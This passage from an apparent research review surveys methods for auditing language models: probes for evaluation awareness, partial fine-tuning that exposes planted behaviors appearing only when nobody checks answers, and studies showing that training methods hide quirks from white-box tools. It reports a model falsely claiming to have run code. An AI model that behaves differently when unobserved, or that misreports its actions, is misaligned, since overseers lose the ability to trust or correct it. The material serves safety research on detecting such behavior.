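*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examines 11 ordinary models for evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from normal use. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, generally separated the two better than the models' answers did. For one model with a billion parameters, a probe ranked a random test above a random normal prompt 87.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 50.8% of the time, barely better than chance. These percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much the activations add. Another model's answers were right 77.0% of the time.

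This kind of knowledge also differs from the secret of U. Two networks can give identical outputs even if only one has activations that separate tests from normal prompts, so a probe may work on one set of weights and fail on another that computes the same function.

A newer method uses training as a test. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on open examples of a suspected behavior, but update only a small random share of the trainable weights. They reason that a model that already has the behavior in some hidden form will learn to show it openly with fewer changes than a model that doesn't.

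Researchers planted five behaviors, such as ignoring obvious risks, that appeared only when a model's instructions suggested that nobody would check its answers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from five control models, even with 100 answers from each model per attack. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished all five from their controls. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, even though the training examples were merely related to the hidden behaviors.

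Kane and colleagues then tested behaviors that no one had planted. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express distress in long conversations, and it learned to do so openly when a smaller share of its weights was fine-tuned than two similar models needed. Qwen3.6 sometimes falsely claims to have run code. After they fine-tuned 5% of its trainable weights, it showed this behavior 64% as strongly as after full fine-tuning. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors it wasn't known to have, the figure was zero. A large automated search had already found prompts that triggered the false claims, so black-box access was enough here too, though it took more work.

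Kane and colleagues used 22 models in all. The method requires the auditor to suspect a particular behavior and supply examples of it. They didn't compare it with other tools in a realistic audit.

Fine-tuning falls between query access and access to the weights. An auditor could fine-tune a network through a company's online service without seeing its weights. But this gives the auditor more information than queries do, because two networks with identical outputs can react differently to the same training.

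### Today's tools and every possible implementation

Prompting revealed the secrets of many of these models, so those secrets are unlike γ, which looks random to every efficient querier. When white-box tools fail, a better method of reading the weights might still succeed. Most of these tools examine activations on ordinary inputs. In the network for U, such inputs almost never activate the units that recognize α, so the tools could easily miss α.

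White-box success is also weaker evidence than it may seem because, unlike the extractor's success, it may not carry over to other implementations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show how much current tools depend on a model's particular weights. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then trained 96 more models to imitate the first group.

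Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of trials on the directly trained models but only 16.3% of trials on the imitators. The rate fell to 5.6% for imitators of models that had learned the quirk from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. No training method consistently produced the easiest or hardest models to audit across quirks, tools and base models. The tools worked best when the auditor could compare a model with an earlier version without the quirk, which auditors of real models often lack.

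These models don't compute exactly the same function, so they aren't strictly implementations of one another. But they share the behavior the auditor is looking for, and changing how the weights were trained to produce it was enough to hide it from most of the tools.
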